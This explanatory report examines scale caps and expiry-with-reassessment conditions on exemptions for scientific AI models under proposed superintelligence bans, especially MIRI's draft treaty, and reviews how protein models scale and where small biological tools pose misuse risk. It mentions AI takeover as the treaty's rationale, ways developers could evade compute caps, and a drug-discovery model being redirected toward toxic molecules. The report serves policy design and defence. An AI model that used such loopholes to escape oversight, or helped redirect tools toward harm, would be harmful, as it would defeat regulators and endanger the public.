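# Scale caps and periodic reassessment as conditions on exemptions for scientific AI models

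## What a conditional exemption does

A domain exemption frees AI models built for a named field, such as protein design or medicine, from a general prohibition or limit on AI. Treaty drafters often call it a carve-out. The exemption is conditional if it holds only while the model or its developer meets a further requirement. One such requirement is a scale cap, which limits the exemption to models below a stated size or amount of computation. Another is an expiry clause, which ends the exemption on a set date unless an authority renews it. The authority can make renewal depend on a reassessment, a repeated test of what the model can do.

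These exemptions now matter in practice because legislators are drafting bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at all mental work. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in both the US and the UK. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American bill in September and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). ControlAI, a non-profit, wrote the British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The American proposal would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of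 Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. Under penalties like these, a laboratory needs to know whether an exemption covers its model before it starts training.

### Compute, parameters and biological models

A current AI model is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the function and adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. A model's size is its number of parameters. Its training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train it. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so a small model trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a large model trained on less.

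The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and each step in the exponent is a tenfold increase. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take roughly a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and would take two years to reach 10^24.

A biological model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes these models, which predict, optimise and generate proteins, genes and even genome-scale sequences, from general-purpose language models, which retrieve scientific information and help to plan experiments. A typical biological model cannot draft a contract or hold a conversation. The distinction is less clear when a developer fine-tunes a general language model by training it further on a smaller specialised dataset, such as medical records. The resulting model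 may be labelled as medical but keep most of its general abilities.

### Why a ban would exempt scientific AI

Supporters of a ban usually object to a particular kind of system. Keep The Future Human, a website that argues against building superintelligence, says the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A protein-design model may be better than any human at its one task, but it has little generality or autonomy. The website's chapter *Engineering the future* therefore proposes ruling out uncontrollable general AI and superintelligence while people continue to build many other forms of AI.

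There is also a legal reason for an exemption. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so drafters tend to regulate the compute used to train it. A FLOP count does not reflect a model's purpose, and is the same for equally long runs on protein sequences and web pages. A ban based on compute will therefore catch large scientific models that its drafters never had in mind.

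The fullest worked example is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries in limiting both the size of training runs and some kinds of AI research. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If a developer exceeds the compute limits without explicit authorisation, the parties are to presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. This presumption would apply even to a hospital consortium whose diagnostic model exceeded the limits, unless the consortium had authorisation.

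### The thresholds and the carve-out in the MIRI draft

Article IV sorts training runs by FLOP. The Coalition Technical Body administers the limits. It works under a Director-General and answers to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China.

| Training run | Ordinary rule | What a carve-out may add |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight | Nothing needed |
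| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports code, data and expected FLOP; American and Chinese inspectors must approve; the Technical Body monitors | Presumption of approval |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Permission, with oversight by the Technical Body |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | No express provision |

These limits are low by the standards of general-purpose AI. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues put the training compute of two freely downloadable language models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a new training run of either size would be illegal. They chose a conservative limit because nobody knows at what scale training produces particularly dangerous capabilities, and because a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. They concede that one drawback of the agreement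 is the loss of beneficial AI capabilities, and the carve-out is the main way to recover some of them.

Article IV(4) allows the Technical Body to authorise carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others that the Director-General deems safe. Any member of the Executive Council can veto the decision. A carve-out can permit training above 10^24 FLOP, and the paragraph sets no numerical cap.

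The last row of the table matters more to scientific developers than it may seem, because "post-training" in the draft covers not only fine-tuning but any further training of a model that existed when the agreement came into force. Teams improving an existing biological model would therefore reach the 10^23 limit first, which is a tenth of the main limit. The general power to grant carve-outs may well extend to these teams, but the sentence on what carve-outs can allow mentions only the other two bands.

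Article VIII covers research rather than training runs. It restricts work on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on training that could escape monitoring. Application-specific research that does not advance general cognitive capabilities remains unrestricted, and the draft encourages it, giving examples that include drug discovery, medical diagnostics and materials science. MIRI's *Summary* likewise lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as permitted. A team could lawfully study protein design under Article VIII and still need an exemption under Article IV to train a large model on what it had learned. If a protein laboratory discovered a far more efficient way to train models of any kind, that work could fall under Article VIII's restrictions.

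An earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article VIII does not expressly permit application-specific research. Its carve-out paragraph covers the same activities as the later one, but a carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member Executive Council, or ten votes in favour. The November draft replaced this vote with an official's judgement that stands unless a Council member objects. Neither version is clearly stricter, because the November draft dropped the requirement for broad support but let either the United States or China block a carve-out alone, which no single state could do before.

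Both versions deal mainly with who may grant an exemption and contain little about what happens afterwards. Neither includes a size limit for an exempted model, an expiry date or a requirement to test the model again, and neither defines "safe". The text also exempts activities without mentioning individual models. If the Director-General approved "medical technology" in the first year, a developer could argue ten years later that the approval still covered a model a thousand times larger.

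The drafters present the text as an example and leave many details to annexes they have not written. The words "with CTB oversight" (the CTB is the Technical Body) would let officials attach a cap or a re-test to any individual exemption above 10^24 FLOP. But nothing would require them to, and a developer that already had an unconditional exemption would have reason to resist new terms.

### Pauses, tests and reviews

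Three other provisions of the draft come close to supplying the missing conditions. Article IV(2)(e) lets the Technical Body pause a training run if monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour. This safeguard presumably covers exempted runs through the oversight requirement, but it applies only during training. It does not cover a finished model that turns out two years later to be more capable than anyone had noticed.

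Under Article XIII, the Technical Body may require evaluations of models after training, but it does not have to. The drafters' commentary gives a good reason to repeat these evaluations, which is that somebody may discover a new way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better on a critical test. The commentary also envisages tests for dangerous abilities in specific domains. The results help determine whether the thresholds need revision, but a bad result does not by itself end a carve-out.

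The scope of Article XIII is also ambiguous, because it applies to models from declared training "within the limits of Article IV". An exempted run of 10^25 FLOP could count as within those limits, since Article IV(4) permits it. But "limits" could also mean the numerical thresholds, in which case the largest exempted models would escape testing. The first reading fits the purpose of the agreement better, but a drafter who borrows this language should remove the ambiguity.

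The remaining provision is the review conference in Article XIV, which meets three years after the agreement takes effect, and every three years after that, to assess how the whole agreement is working. Delegates could discuss carve-outs there, but no carve-out lapses if they don't. The drafters acknowledge that three years may be too long for such a fast-moving field.

The draft contains one rule that resembles an expiry clause, but it applies to emergency powers and not to exemptions. In an emergency the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds immediately, and MIRI explains that such a change lasts up to thirty days before it requires the Council's approval. By default, then, an urgent tightening of the rules lapses within a month, while a relaxation for an exempted activity continues indefinitely. The drafters probably did not intend this difference.

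### Two different risks

One risk of exempting a model is that it gains general capability, the ability across many unrelated tasks that a superintelligence ban is meant to restrain. This could happen gradually and in good faith, as when a developer adds ordinary text, computer code and planning tasks to a medical model because they make it better at medicine. A company could also deliberately evade the ban by training a general system and calling it medical.

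The other possibility is that the model stays narrow but gains a dangerous capability within its field, meaning one that would materially help someone cause mass harm. For example, a biological model could help to design a harmful agent. Such a model might be useless at everything else. It would bring nobody closer to superintelligence, and a test of general intelligence alone would not detect the dangerous capability.

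In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues describe misalignment and AI takeover as the primary reason for a halt, and treat misuse, including the development of novel biological weapons, as a further danger that a halt would help reduce. Their compute thresholds follow from that priority, so there is no reason to expect them to mark the point at which a biological model becomes hazardous. Keep The Future Human, which discusses compute limits in general, accepts that a hard cap could probably prevent runaway superintelligence but might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems.

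An exemption for protein design might have a cap of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to exceed that figure, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had done so by 2025. The cap would therefore make it difficult to train a leading general-purpose model by labeling it a biological one, at least with the methods of that time. But it would not restrict a model a thousand times smaller that was trained on especially hazardous data.

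How badly it fails depends on what makes models in the field dangerous, and size is only one possible factor. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) stresses that biological models depend heavily on large volumes of relevant data, and suggests that some types of data may be particularly useful for misuse. On that view, controlling a small set of sensitive data would reduce risk more than limiting compute, and would leave the great majority of biological data open to researchers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that the risk also depends on people's expertise and intent, their access to laboratories and materials, and the safeguards around them, none of which a FLOP count measures.

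### The two conditions

A scale cap is the easier condition to administer. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and inspectors can check the estimate against the code and the chips, so disputes about whether a model qualifies can be addressed before the model exists. The MIRI drafters similarly defend numerical limits as a way to avoid arguments over qualitative language. With a cap, the regulator also does not have to judge whether a developer is sincere, because a general model falsely labeled as scientific must still stay under the cap. The weakness of a cap is that size is only a proxy for what the regulator cares about. The drafter has to choose between compute and parameters and pick a number, for which other laws offer several options. The drafter also has to keep that number current as algorithmic progress (better methods and data) lets developers reach the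 same capability with less compute.

An expiry clause with reassessment requires a direct test of capability, and it mainly changes who has to act. Under an open-ended exemption, the regulator must notice a problem, gather evidence and withdraw the exemption. With an expiry date, the exemption ends unless the developer shows that the model still qualifies, though expiry cannot recall copies the developer has already published. Other treaties have used various kinds of expiry rules, so the legal form is familiar. Designing the test is harder. It needs serious elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, because a weak result may otherwise reflect only a half-hearted examination. It also has to cover both general capability and dangerous capability in the model's own field. If examiners measured only general capability, they would renew the exemption of a protein model that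 had become dangerous in its specialty.

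## Whether biological models become more capable as they grow

A scale cap limits what a scientific model can do only if ability grows with size. In biological models, this holds only for some tasks. Models have become steadily better at predicting the shapes of proteins as they have grown. But a model with 650 million parameters predicts the effects of mutations better than a 15-billion-parameter model from the same family.

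### Training loss and task performance

The loss measures a model's errors on its training task. A language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words, and a protein language model does the same with amino acids, the building blocks whose order defines a protein. In a common version, developers hide some of the amino acids in a sequence, and the model assigns a probability to each of the twenty candidates for each gap. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct amino acid, so it falls as the predictions improve. It tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and compute. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law and use it to forecast the loss of a large model from a few small ones.

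A low loss is useful only if it brings better performance on tasks that people care about, such as answering questions or finding a mutation that causes disease. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined this link in language models, using 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), performance closely followed a simple formula based on the loss. On the others, performance fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, or showed no trend. Some tasks showed breakthroughs, where models made little progress until they reached a certain scale and then improved sharply. Breakthroughs are a problem for regulators, because tests of models below a cap would give little warning of what a slightly larger one could do.

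The 39% excludes tasks on which larger models improve erratically, so the share of tasks on which they improve may be higher. The results also depend on experimental details. When Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, three showed different trends in the two groups' results. One of the three seemed to have no trend in one group's data only because that group's models were too similar in loss.

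The 46 tasks came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which found that average performance across many tasks was predictable and left individual tasks to future work. Both findings can be true because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel out in an average. General capability is a kind of average over many tasks, so model size may be a fairly good indicator of it. A dangerous capability is closer to a single task, and forecasts for single tasks are much less reliable.

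More recent work on text models explains some of the irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability if the training data stay the same, even when the model's size and design change. Regulators will rarely be able to hold the data fixed, because laboratories that apply for exemptions will usually have trained on different data. The laboratory with the larger model or the lower loss may therefore not have the more capable system.

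### How researchers score mutation predictions

Much of the evidence on protein models comes from one kind of test. In a deep mutational scan, laboratory workers make many altered versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, collects 217 of these experiments, which cover about 2.4 million variants. The model receives none of the measurements. Instead, as Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *ProtLingo*, researchers hide the altered position and compare two of the model's probabilities:

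score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.6 and the replacement 0.06, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3. For a variant with several changes, researchers add up the scores. A strongly negative total means the variant looks unlike natural proteins. Natural selection tends to remove proteins that do not work, so an unnatural-looking variant is often defective.

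Researchers then rank the variants twice, once by the model's score and once by the laboratory measurement, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. ProteinGym averages the results so that five categories (activity, binding, expression, stability and the fitness of the whole organism) count equally. The models that Li and colleagues compared scored between 0.34 and 0.40, which is much better than chance but too low to trust their predictions for any single mutation.

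### More data at a fixed size

Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, used this test to study the effect of more training data. They compared fourteen versions of the AMPLIFY model, each with 120 million parameters. AMPLIFY's developers had trained one version for each year from 2011 to 2024, using the public protein database UniRef100 as it stood that year. Spinner and colleagues scored all fourteen on 213 ProteinGym experiments, leaving out four whose proteins were too long for the model.

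Later versions generally did better, but performance did not improve every year. The average correlation reached 0.38 in the best year. It fell between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained about a billion sequences. Many of the new entries closely resembled old ones. Results for proteins with many known relatives tended to improve with the extra data, while results for those with few relatives improved less or got worse. The clearest gain was for β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme, where the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6.

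Laboratory measurements made a bigger difference. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple regression to 10% of the measurements for each protein, the average correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80% it reached about 0.675. These two figures are probably too high, because the same position in a protein could appear in both the training and the test data. For β-lactamase, a regression trained on one experiment predicted later experiments about as well as a model trained on roughly a decade of database growth. This test also favoured the regression, because the experiments covered nearly the same mutations.

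Drafters should cite this study carefully. Spinner and colleagues mention the 39% result as a reason to doubt that loss predicts performance, but that figure describes text models, and they offer no equivalent for proteins. They also kept the number of parameters constant, so their results cannot show whether larger models do better. The results do show that fourteen models with identical status under a parameter cap can differ considerably in ability, and that a modest set of measurements can improve a small model more than years of additional sequences can.

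### Larger models and mutation effects

*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three model families in which the largest models rank mutations less accurately than smaller ones.

| Model family | Better at ranking mutations | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million and 3 billion parameters | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
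| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

This happens because larger models reach a lower loss by giving higher probabilities to the amino acids that occur in nature. If a model is almost certain of every amino acid in a protein, every mutation looks bad and the ranking of mutations carries little information. Very small models have the opposite problem, because their probabilities are so vague that almost every mutation looks harmless.

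Hou and colleagues illustrate this with PTEN, a human protein in which about 20% of mutations proved harmful in the laboratory. An ESM2 model with 150 million parameters reproduced that pattern, and its scores correlated at 0.55 with measurements of cell growth and 0.46 with measurements of stability. The smallest ESM2 model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion, both had correlations below 0.3. Across 154 experiments, accuracy peaked where the model gave each of a protein's natural amino acids a probability of about 0.3. ESM2 models of every size performed about equally well on proteins in that range.

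The ESM2 models share a training dataset, so differences in data cannot explain the decline. Among text models trained on the same data, a lower loss reliably indicates greater ability, but for this task it stops doing so.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a related pattern inside the models. A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, and researchers can compute a mutation score after each one. In ESM2 models with fewer than 650 million parameters, the scores improved fairly steadily from layer to layer. In models of that size or larger, performance was already strong by the middle layers, and later layers added little.

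*AI for Biologists*, a November 2026 review by Cai, Kleist and colleagues, likewise concludes that larger protein language models do not consistently predict mutation effects better. On this point the review is an expert reading of earlier studies, including the one that introduced ProteinGym, and adds no new measurements. Cai, Kleist and colleagues credit recent progress on unfamiliar proteins and species mainly to richer inputs, such as information about local structure attached to each amino acid. They think that new types of data, and models designed for them, may help more than scale alone.

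The results of the ProtLingo comparison from September 2026 fit a curve that rises and then levels off. Li and colleagues write that larger dense encoders, which use all their parameters on every input, generally achieved the strongest scores. But they tested only a few models under uniform conditions, and none had more than 650 million parameters, which is about where ESM2 peaks in the other studies. ESM2 improved from 0.388 at 150 million parameters to 0.403 at 650 million, while ProtBert, with 420 million, scored only 0.343.

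ProtLingo scored 0.399. Li and colleagues built it by adding specialised components to the 150-million-parameter ESM2 model, and it uses only 153 million parameters at a time. Its better design closed almost three quarters of the gap in scores between that model and the 650-million-parameter one.

A large model's poor ranking of mutations may also understate what it can do. The standard test uses the model's raw probabilities, and even if these are overconfident, the model could still contain useful information that further training would bring out. Profluent, the company that developed ProGen3, reports that its larger models gain more from training on laboratory data. In Li and colleagues' tests with laboratory data, the larger ESM2 model outperformed the smaller one on all three sets of measurements, though the larger model again had only 650 million parameters. A regulator who saw ProGen3's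 46-billion-parameter model score below the 1-billion-parameter one should not assume that the larger model would be less capable after fine-tuning.

### Structure prediction and protein design

Increasing model size has more consistently improved predictions of a protein's folded shape. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, trained its ESMC models at 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. One test measures how well a model predicts which amino acids end up close together in the folded protein. For a protein of length L, researchers take the model's L most confident predictions and calculate the fraction that are correct. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that this fraction rises predictably with training compute, and that the larger models' results were correctly predicted from small training runs. The gains showed no sign of diminishing up to 6 billion parameters.

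According to Biohub's *ESMC 600M* model card, the three models took about 1.3 × 10^22, 2.2 × 10^22 and 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. All three fall in the middle band of the MIRI draft treaty, where training is allowed with approval. A developer could therefore have achieved all of these improvements without an exemption from the upper limit, if inspectors had approved each run.

The gains also depended on data. In slides on *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology* (a 2026 preprint by Candido, Hayes and colleagues), Yoo reports that the older ESM2 models levelled off on this test because they had only about 50 million training sequences. Biohub trained ESMC on 2.8 billion. Suitable data are limited in biology. Cai and colleagues note that ESM3, one of the largest protein models, was trained on about 771 billion tokens (the units of data a model processes), roughly a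 twentieth as many as the language model Llama 3. Protein and language tokens do not carry the same amount of information, but a developer who adds parameters without more varied data may gain little.

Better methods also weaken the link between size and ability. The ESMC model with 300 million parameters performs about as well as the ESM2 model with 650 million, and the ESMC model with 600 million rivals an ESM2 model five times its size.

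ESMFold2, which Biohub released in 2026, turns the output of ESMC into detailed three-dimensional structures. Yoo reports that its accuracy on single proteins and on pairs of proteins rises with the compute used to train ESMC. This is some of the best evidence that scale improves performance on a task of practical value. Biohub also used ESMFold2 to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, for five targets in cancer and immunology. Biohub (2026) reports that 36–88% of compact designs and 15–29% of antibody-derived designs bound their targets in the laboratory. The release gives no comparable rates for a smaller model, so these figures don't show how much the model's size contributed.

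A cap on training compute would also not limit the compute used to run a model, which can improve accuracy too. According to Biohub's model card for ESMFold2, extra computation while the model is in use can dramatically improve its accuracy, especially for antibodies attached to their targets.

ByteDance's SeedFold is another large structure predictor. *SeedFold* (2025) reports better results than Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks in a shared benchmark. ByteDance widened the network, reduced the computation needed for a central calculation and expanded the training set to 26.5 million samples. The results are consistent with a benefit from size but do not separate it from the effects of the other changes.

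The case for scale in protein design rests largely on ProGen3, a family of models that generate new protein sequences. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes how Profluent worked out the best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, then trained models of up to 46 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion amino acid tokens. In laboratory tests, Profluent found that the larger models could generate working proteins from a wider range of protein families. Air Street Press' *Biology has scaling laws too*, an investor's summary, adds that the larger models' output was less repetitive and included kinds of sequence that smaller models did not produce. Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* calls these results the first real-world evidence of scaling laws for protein design. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion,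 but its evidence includes laboratory tests as well as model loss.

The largest ProGen3 model generates more varied proteins than the smaller ones but is worse than some of them at ranking mutations. A statute that treats parameter count as a measure of "biological capability" would have to specify which of these abilities it means.

Biohub's *ESM3* is a family of generative models with 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters. Its developers likewise say that larger models discover more about the structure and function of proteins. However, the comparison with their earlier models does not isolate the effect of size, because ESM3 also has a different design that works with structure and function as well as sequence.

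Results within the ESM family are more uneven. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) examined four sizes of ESM3 and six of ESM2. Larger models represented proteins from some virus families as more like ordinary cellular proteins, but other virus families did not show the same increase. The virus families that showed it in ESMC also showed it in ESM2 and ESM3, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. These results describe the models' internal representations and do not directly measure task performance. Still, an average over all proteins could hide a large change in the few that concern a regulator.

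Even where size helps, other factors may matter more. Microsoft tested how many of the proteins generated by its Dayhoff models could be produced in living cells. Cells could produce 35.7% of the proteins from a model with 3 billion parameters, but 51.7% of those from a model with 170 million parameters whose training data included synthetic sequences based on protein structures.

### Which tasks improve with size

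The evidence supports different answers for different tasks, and in some cases no answer yet.

| Task | Effect of size | Basis and main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which amino acids touch | Improves | ESMC up to 6 billion parameters; ESM2 levelled off with less data |
| Predicting full protein structures | Improves | ESMFold2 gains from a more heavily trained ESMC; SeedFold changed design and data too |
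| Generating varied, working proteins | Improves | ProGen3 up to 46 billion parameters, as reported by its developer |
| Ranking mutations without laboratory data | Levels off, then often declines | Three model families; ESM2 peaks at about 650 million parameters |
| Ranking mutations after training on laboratory data | Probably improves | Profluent's results and a small ESM2 comparison |
| Interpreting DNA, RNA and cell measurements | Little measured | Most studies compare models with simpler methods |
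| Designing a harmful agent | Not measured | These benchmarks do not test for it |
| Tasks outside biology | Not measured | Most of these models cannot accept such tasks |

The studies of DNA, RNA and cell models that Cai and colleagues review mostly compare large models with simple ones, and the large models often do no better. DNA language models showed inconsistent gains over small models trained for a specific task. After researchers removed close relatives of the training data from one structure test, most of 21 RNA models did no better on it than a basic encoding of the sequence. Simple linear models matched or beat much larger ones at predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, although several of the larger models came out ahead under a better-calibrated measure. These comparisons are a reason to doubt that a large model is necessarily capable, but they do not show how performance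 would change if the same model were ten times larger.

Judging by the table, a cap meant to slow progress within biology would have very uneven effects. A limit of 3 billion parameters would exclude the largest ESMC and ProGen3 models, which are the best in their families at predicting structure and generating varied proteins. It would barely affect the standard kind of mutation prediction, because smaller models already do it at least as well as larger ones.

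### Abilities outside biology

All the scaling results for biological models described above come from tests within biology, so the main reason to expect little general capability from a protein model is its design. ESM2 reads and writes the twenty standard amino acids. It cannot take a question in English or write a computer program. It cannot even score a change in DNA, because its vocabulary has no symbols for the letters of DNA, and adding parameters does not change that vocabulary. Cai and colleagues conclude that each biological model is useful mainly for the range of data and tasks its developers built it for.

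Within that range, training produces some breadth. ESMC learned only to fill gaps in sequences, yet Yoo reports that its middle layers contain information about which reactions an enzyme carries out, while later layers contain more about which distant parts of a protein touch. Such breadth could make one model useful for many biological purposes, but it is much narrower than the ability to plan, write software or operate a business.

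However, a model that cannot express an answer in English might still have learned general ways of handling patterns. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning small and large protein models on text and checking whether the large one learns unusually fast, but none of the scaling studies above did so. The argument also doesn't apply to every model labeled biological, because some are trained on both text and biological data.

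Other systems gain general abilities by connecting a biological model to a language model. Cai and colleagues describe several ways to do this, such as having the language model call the biological model as a tool or receive its internal representation of a DNA sequence as input. One such system, BioReason, combines a language model with a DNA model. On a test of whether DNA variants cause disease, the language model alone was right 49% of the time, and adding the DNA model Evo 2 raised this to 80%. On questions it could answer from a written description of the gene, the language model alone was right 90% of the time, and adding the DNA model made little difference.

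A later check found that BioReason was just as accurate when researchers shuffled its biological inputs, so it is unclear how much the system used the DNA. But its ability to read questions and explain answers clearly came from the language model. If an exemption counts only the parameters of the biological component, a developer could attach a general-purpose language model of any size and remain under the cap.

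## Dangerous capability in small models

Scaling studies of biological models test ordinary skills, such as predicting a protein's shape, so they do not show whether a model small enough to fit under a cap could still help someone cause mass harm. The policy research institute RAND Europe and the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) assessed dangerous capabilities more directly. Their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools (2025) rates individual tools by what a malicious user could do with them and how easily that user could get them.

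### The Global Risk Index

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team chose which tools to rate. The team divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen properties. A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested 196 more and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the total as 1,107.) The team narrowed these to 367 tools with possible frontier capabilities, and finally to 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and potential misuses.

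Assessors gave each finalist a single score that combined its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated thirteen tools "Red", meaning high concern. Several of them could perform functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Fifteen more were "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026).

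Availability counts towards the score, so a tool can get a worse rating because anyone can download it, and the 13 Red tools are not necessarily the most capable. The finalists came from the leading edge of the field, so the results don't mean that 23% of all biological tools are dangerous.

Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, though this figure is partly a result of the scoring method, which treats openness as a risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a more informative finding that a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities did not correlate with its accessibility. Developers were apparently not restricting access to the more hazardous tools more tightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had safeguards of any kind.

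The Index does not give the sizes of the Red tools. Outsiders cannot look up their parameter counts or training compute because RAND Europe and CLTR did not name the finalists. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid helping misusers. The best indirect evidence comes from *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's database covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, in categories adapted from the Index. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Training compute ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP among models whose developers reported enough to estimate it.

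Under the MIRI draft treaty, a developer needs an exemption only above 10^24 FLOP and needs no approval below 10^22. If the Red tools resemble the rest of the field, few or none would need a domain exemption, and a cap of 10^25 FLOP would exclude none of them. They may be larger than average, because they come from a state-of-the-art group, and Epoch AI has compute estimates for only a small subset of its database. But even the largest biology-specific training runs it found used about a hundredth as much compute as frontier language models. Epoch AI concludes that compute does not seem to be the main bottleneck for biological AI and may matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. It considers the availability and quality of data more important.

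RAND is turning the Index, which it calls "mostly static and descriptive", into a permanent monitoring system called the Risk Index Observatory. The project entry, dated 1 June 2026, is on a RAND page about terrorism risk management. RAND's description of the project repeats the 13 Red and 15 Amber ratings and adds no new ones. RAND plans to search for new tools automatically, screen them with a language model and then have experts review them. It would publish summaries and give trusted governments the detailed assessments.

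RAND also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own models. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate, so a developer could not use a favourable result to renew an exemption. The expert ratings could be more useful to a licensing authority because they would show when a tool's risk had changed since it was exempted.

### The 2022 toxic-molecule demonstration

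The best-known example of a small scientific model with a dangerous use predates the Index. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts how, in 2022, researchers redirected an AI model designed for drug discovery towards toxic molecules. Drug developers need to predict toxicity in order to avoid it, and the same knowledge can be used to seek it out.

The researchers changed the model's goal without needing a larger model. A regulator who looked only at parameters or training compute would have seen almost no difference between the safe version and the harmful one, and an exemption for drug discovery could have covered both. The demonstration produced candidate molecules on a computer but did not establish that someone with bad intentions could make or use them.

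### Training data

Biological models learn mainly from sequences, so their developers can try to prevent a dangerous capability by leaving out the sequences it depends on. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, from the training data of their large DNA model. ESM3's developers removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of the open version.

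*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that data filtering made the open version of ESM3 substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss of ability elsewhere. The effect on Evo 2 is harder to judge, because nobody knows how well it would have performed if it had been trained on the excluded genomes.

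Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran a controlled version of the experiment. They trained protein models with the ESM2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then scored each model's ranking of mutations by its Spearman correlation with laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest.

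| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Viral proteins left out | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Without the viral data, the same increase in size improved the models only about 36% as much on viral proteins, but almost exactly as much on other proteins. Most of the difference on viral proteins came from a single virus family, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular virus.

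Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of excluding viral proteins from the training data of models with 650 million parameters. Removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses, about 0.1% of the database entries, raised the loss on viral proteins almost two thirds as much as removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8%. When the researchers excluded only some virus families, the models did not make up for the gap by generalising from the others. These results favour legal triggers based on data, at least for capabilities that depend on a recognisable set of sequences.

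Size also matters once the relevant data are present. The models trained on all proteins became steadily better at viral tasks as they grew. But the largest took only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, by the common estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. Under the MIRI draft, a laboratory could have trained all of these models without asking permission.

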